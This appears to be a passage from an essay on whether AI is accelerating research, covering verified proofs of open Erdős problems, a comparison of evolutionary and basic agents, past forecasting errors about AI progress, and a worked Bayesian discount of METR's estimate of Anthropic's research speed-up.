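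A proof that passes this check is valid even if the system wrote a million proofs and all the others were invalid. By contrast, if someone trains a million equally good networks and reports the best score, noise inflates that score by almost five standard deviations on average. Leakage can't make a proof false either. It could only mean that the system copied the idea, and these problems were open, so there was no known proof to copy.

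The proofs are also evidence that AI can invent. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. That construction is a much clearer case of invention than most of the agents' machine-learning results, which use familiar techniques.

But a correct proof does not show that the system's design was necessary. The basic agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested in May 2026 also solved all nine Erdős problems that their evolutionary agent had solved. The proofs establish that the problems were solved, but they do not support the claim that evolution finds proofs that simpler methods cannot.

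The comparison even favoured the elaborate agent. It had already solved all nine problems, so the basic agent could tie but never win. A fairer test would give both agents the same budget on a random sample of all 353 problems. The sample would have to be large, since the elaborate agent solved only

$$\frac{9}{353} = 2.5\%$$

of them, or two or three in every hundred.

Success in mathematics also may not carry over to all of AI research. Lean can check a proof without training a model, while testing a new training method may need expensive experiments at several model sizes. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured in 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment has the same limit, because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

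### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which is a reason not to predict slow progress just because individual discoveries are doubtful. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

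Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a best score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

One unexpectedly strong generation of models could have caused many of these errors, so they are not independent. Revenue is also an indirect measure of research progress, and its growth can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's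 about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

Still, the forecasting record is a good reason not to conclude from NAS that progress will generally be slow. When random search matches an elaborate algorithm, the algorithm doesn't deserve credit for the improvement, but the network is still better. If simple sampling from a language model works as well as code evolution, discoveries may even become more common, because more people can make them without building a complicated system. Overall progress also comes from compute, data and many small improvements that nobody announces as discoveries.

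A forecaster can discount METR's estimate in the same way as the score of a winning architecture. As an illustration, suppose that before the assessment someone expected a speed-up of 1.2, with an 80% range of about 0.8 to 1.8. That centre is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. Treat METR's estimate of 2 as a noisy measurement with an 80% range of 1.3 to 3. On a logarithmic scale, the two standard deviations are about 0.30 and 0.33, so the measurement gets a weight of

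$$r = \frac{0.30^2}{0.30^2+0.33^2} = 0.45,$$

and the revised estimate is

$$\exp\left[\ln 1.2 + 0.45\,(\ln 2 - \ln 1.2)\right] = 1.5.$$

After this discount, Anthropic would still be progressing about 50% faster than before. The estimate could be too low, because METR may already have allowed for some of the same doubts when it chose its range. It also applies to only one company, and Google DeepMind's steady index is a reason to expect a smaller speed-up across the industry.
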